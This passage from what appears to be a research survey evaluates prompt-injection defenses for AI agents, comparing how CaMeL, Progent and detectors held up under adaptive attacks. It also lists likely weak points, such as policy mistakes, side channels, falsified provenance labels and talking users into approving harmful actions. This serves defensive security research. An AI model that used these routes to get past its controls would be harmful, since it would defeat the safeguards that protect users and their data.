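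The defenses may also depend on well-defined tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to a coding agent that types free-form commands into a command line. In tests on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each defense, neither defense measurably improved security. This result applies only to these adaptations. A single command can read, change and send data at once, so it is harder to write a narrow rule for it than for a tool that only sends email.

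### Whether the strong tests have been run

One reading of these results is that action-level defenses have withstood the adaptive attacks tried so far. Attack success rose sharply against detectors when AutoDojo adapted to them, but barely changed against CaMeL and Progent. Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect this, arguing that rewording an attack cannot beat CaMeL or ROPE as long as their policies are right, because new wording does not change where a value came from.

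The other possible explanation is that nobody has yet attacked these defenses as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve earlier ones. In a rough comparison using PIGuard, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Nasr and colleagues' search, with up to 800 attempts per case and much more feedback, succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and cases differ, but the results show that a defense can stop over 95% of AutoDojo's attacks and still fail against a stronger attacker. Progent's scores on AutoDojo are in the same range as PIGuard's.

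For Progent, the second reading is more convincing. A language model that reads untrusted data writes Progent's rules, so an attacker can search for text that misleads the model, as with a detector. LaunchSafe's attack was one attempt at this, and AutoDojo's search was short and tuned to a different policy-writing model. For CaMeL, a longer search for better wording would probably achieve little. The more promising targets are policy mistakes, side channels and the user who approves exceptions. AgentDyn, AutoDojo and the Amazon study did not try to exploit the side channels or the user.

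Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol that would cover these targets. The attacker knows the policy, optimises against the running defense, tries to falsify the labels that record where data came from, and tries to talk the user into approving harmful actions. Testers would also count how often the defense asks for approval, because a defense can keep both security and utility high by passing every difficult decision to the user. Users who have approved many harmless requests may stop reading them.
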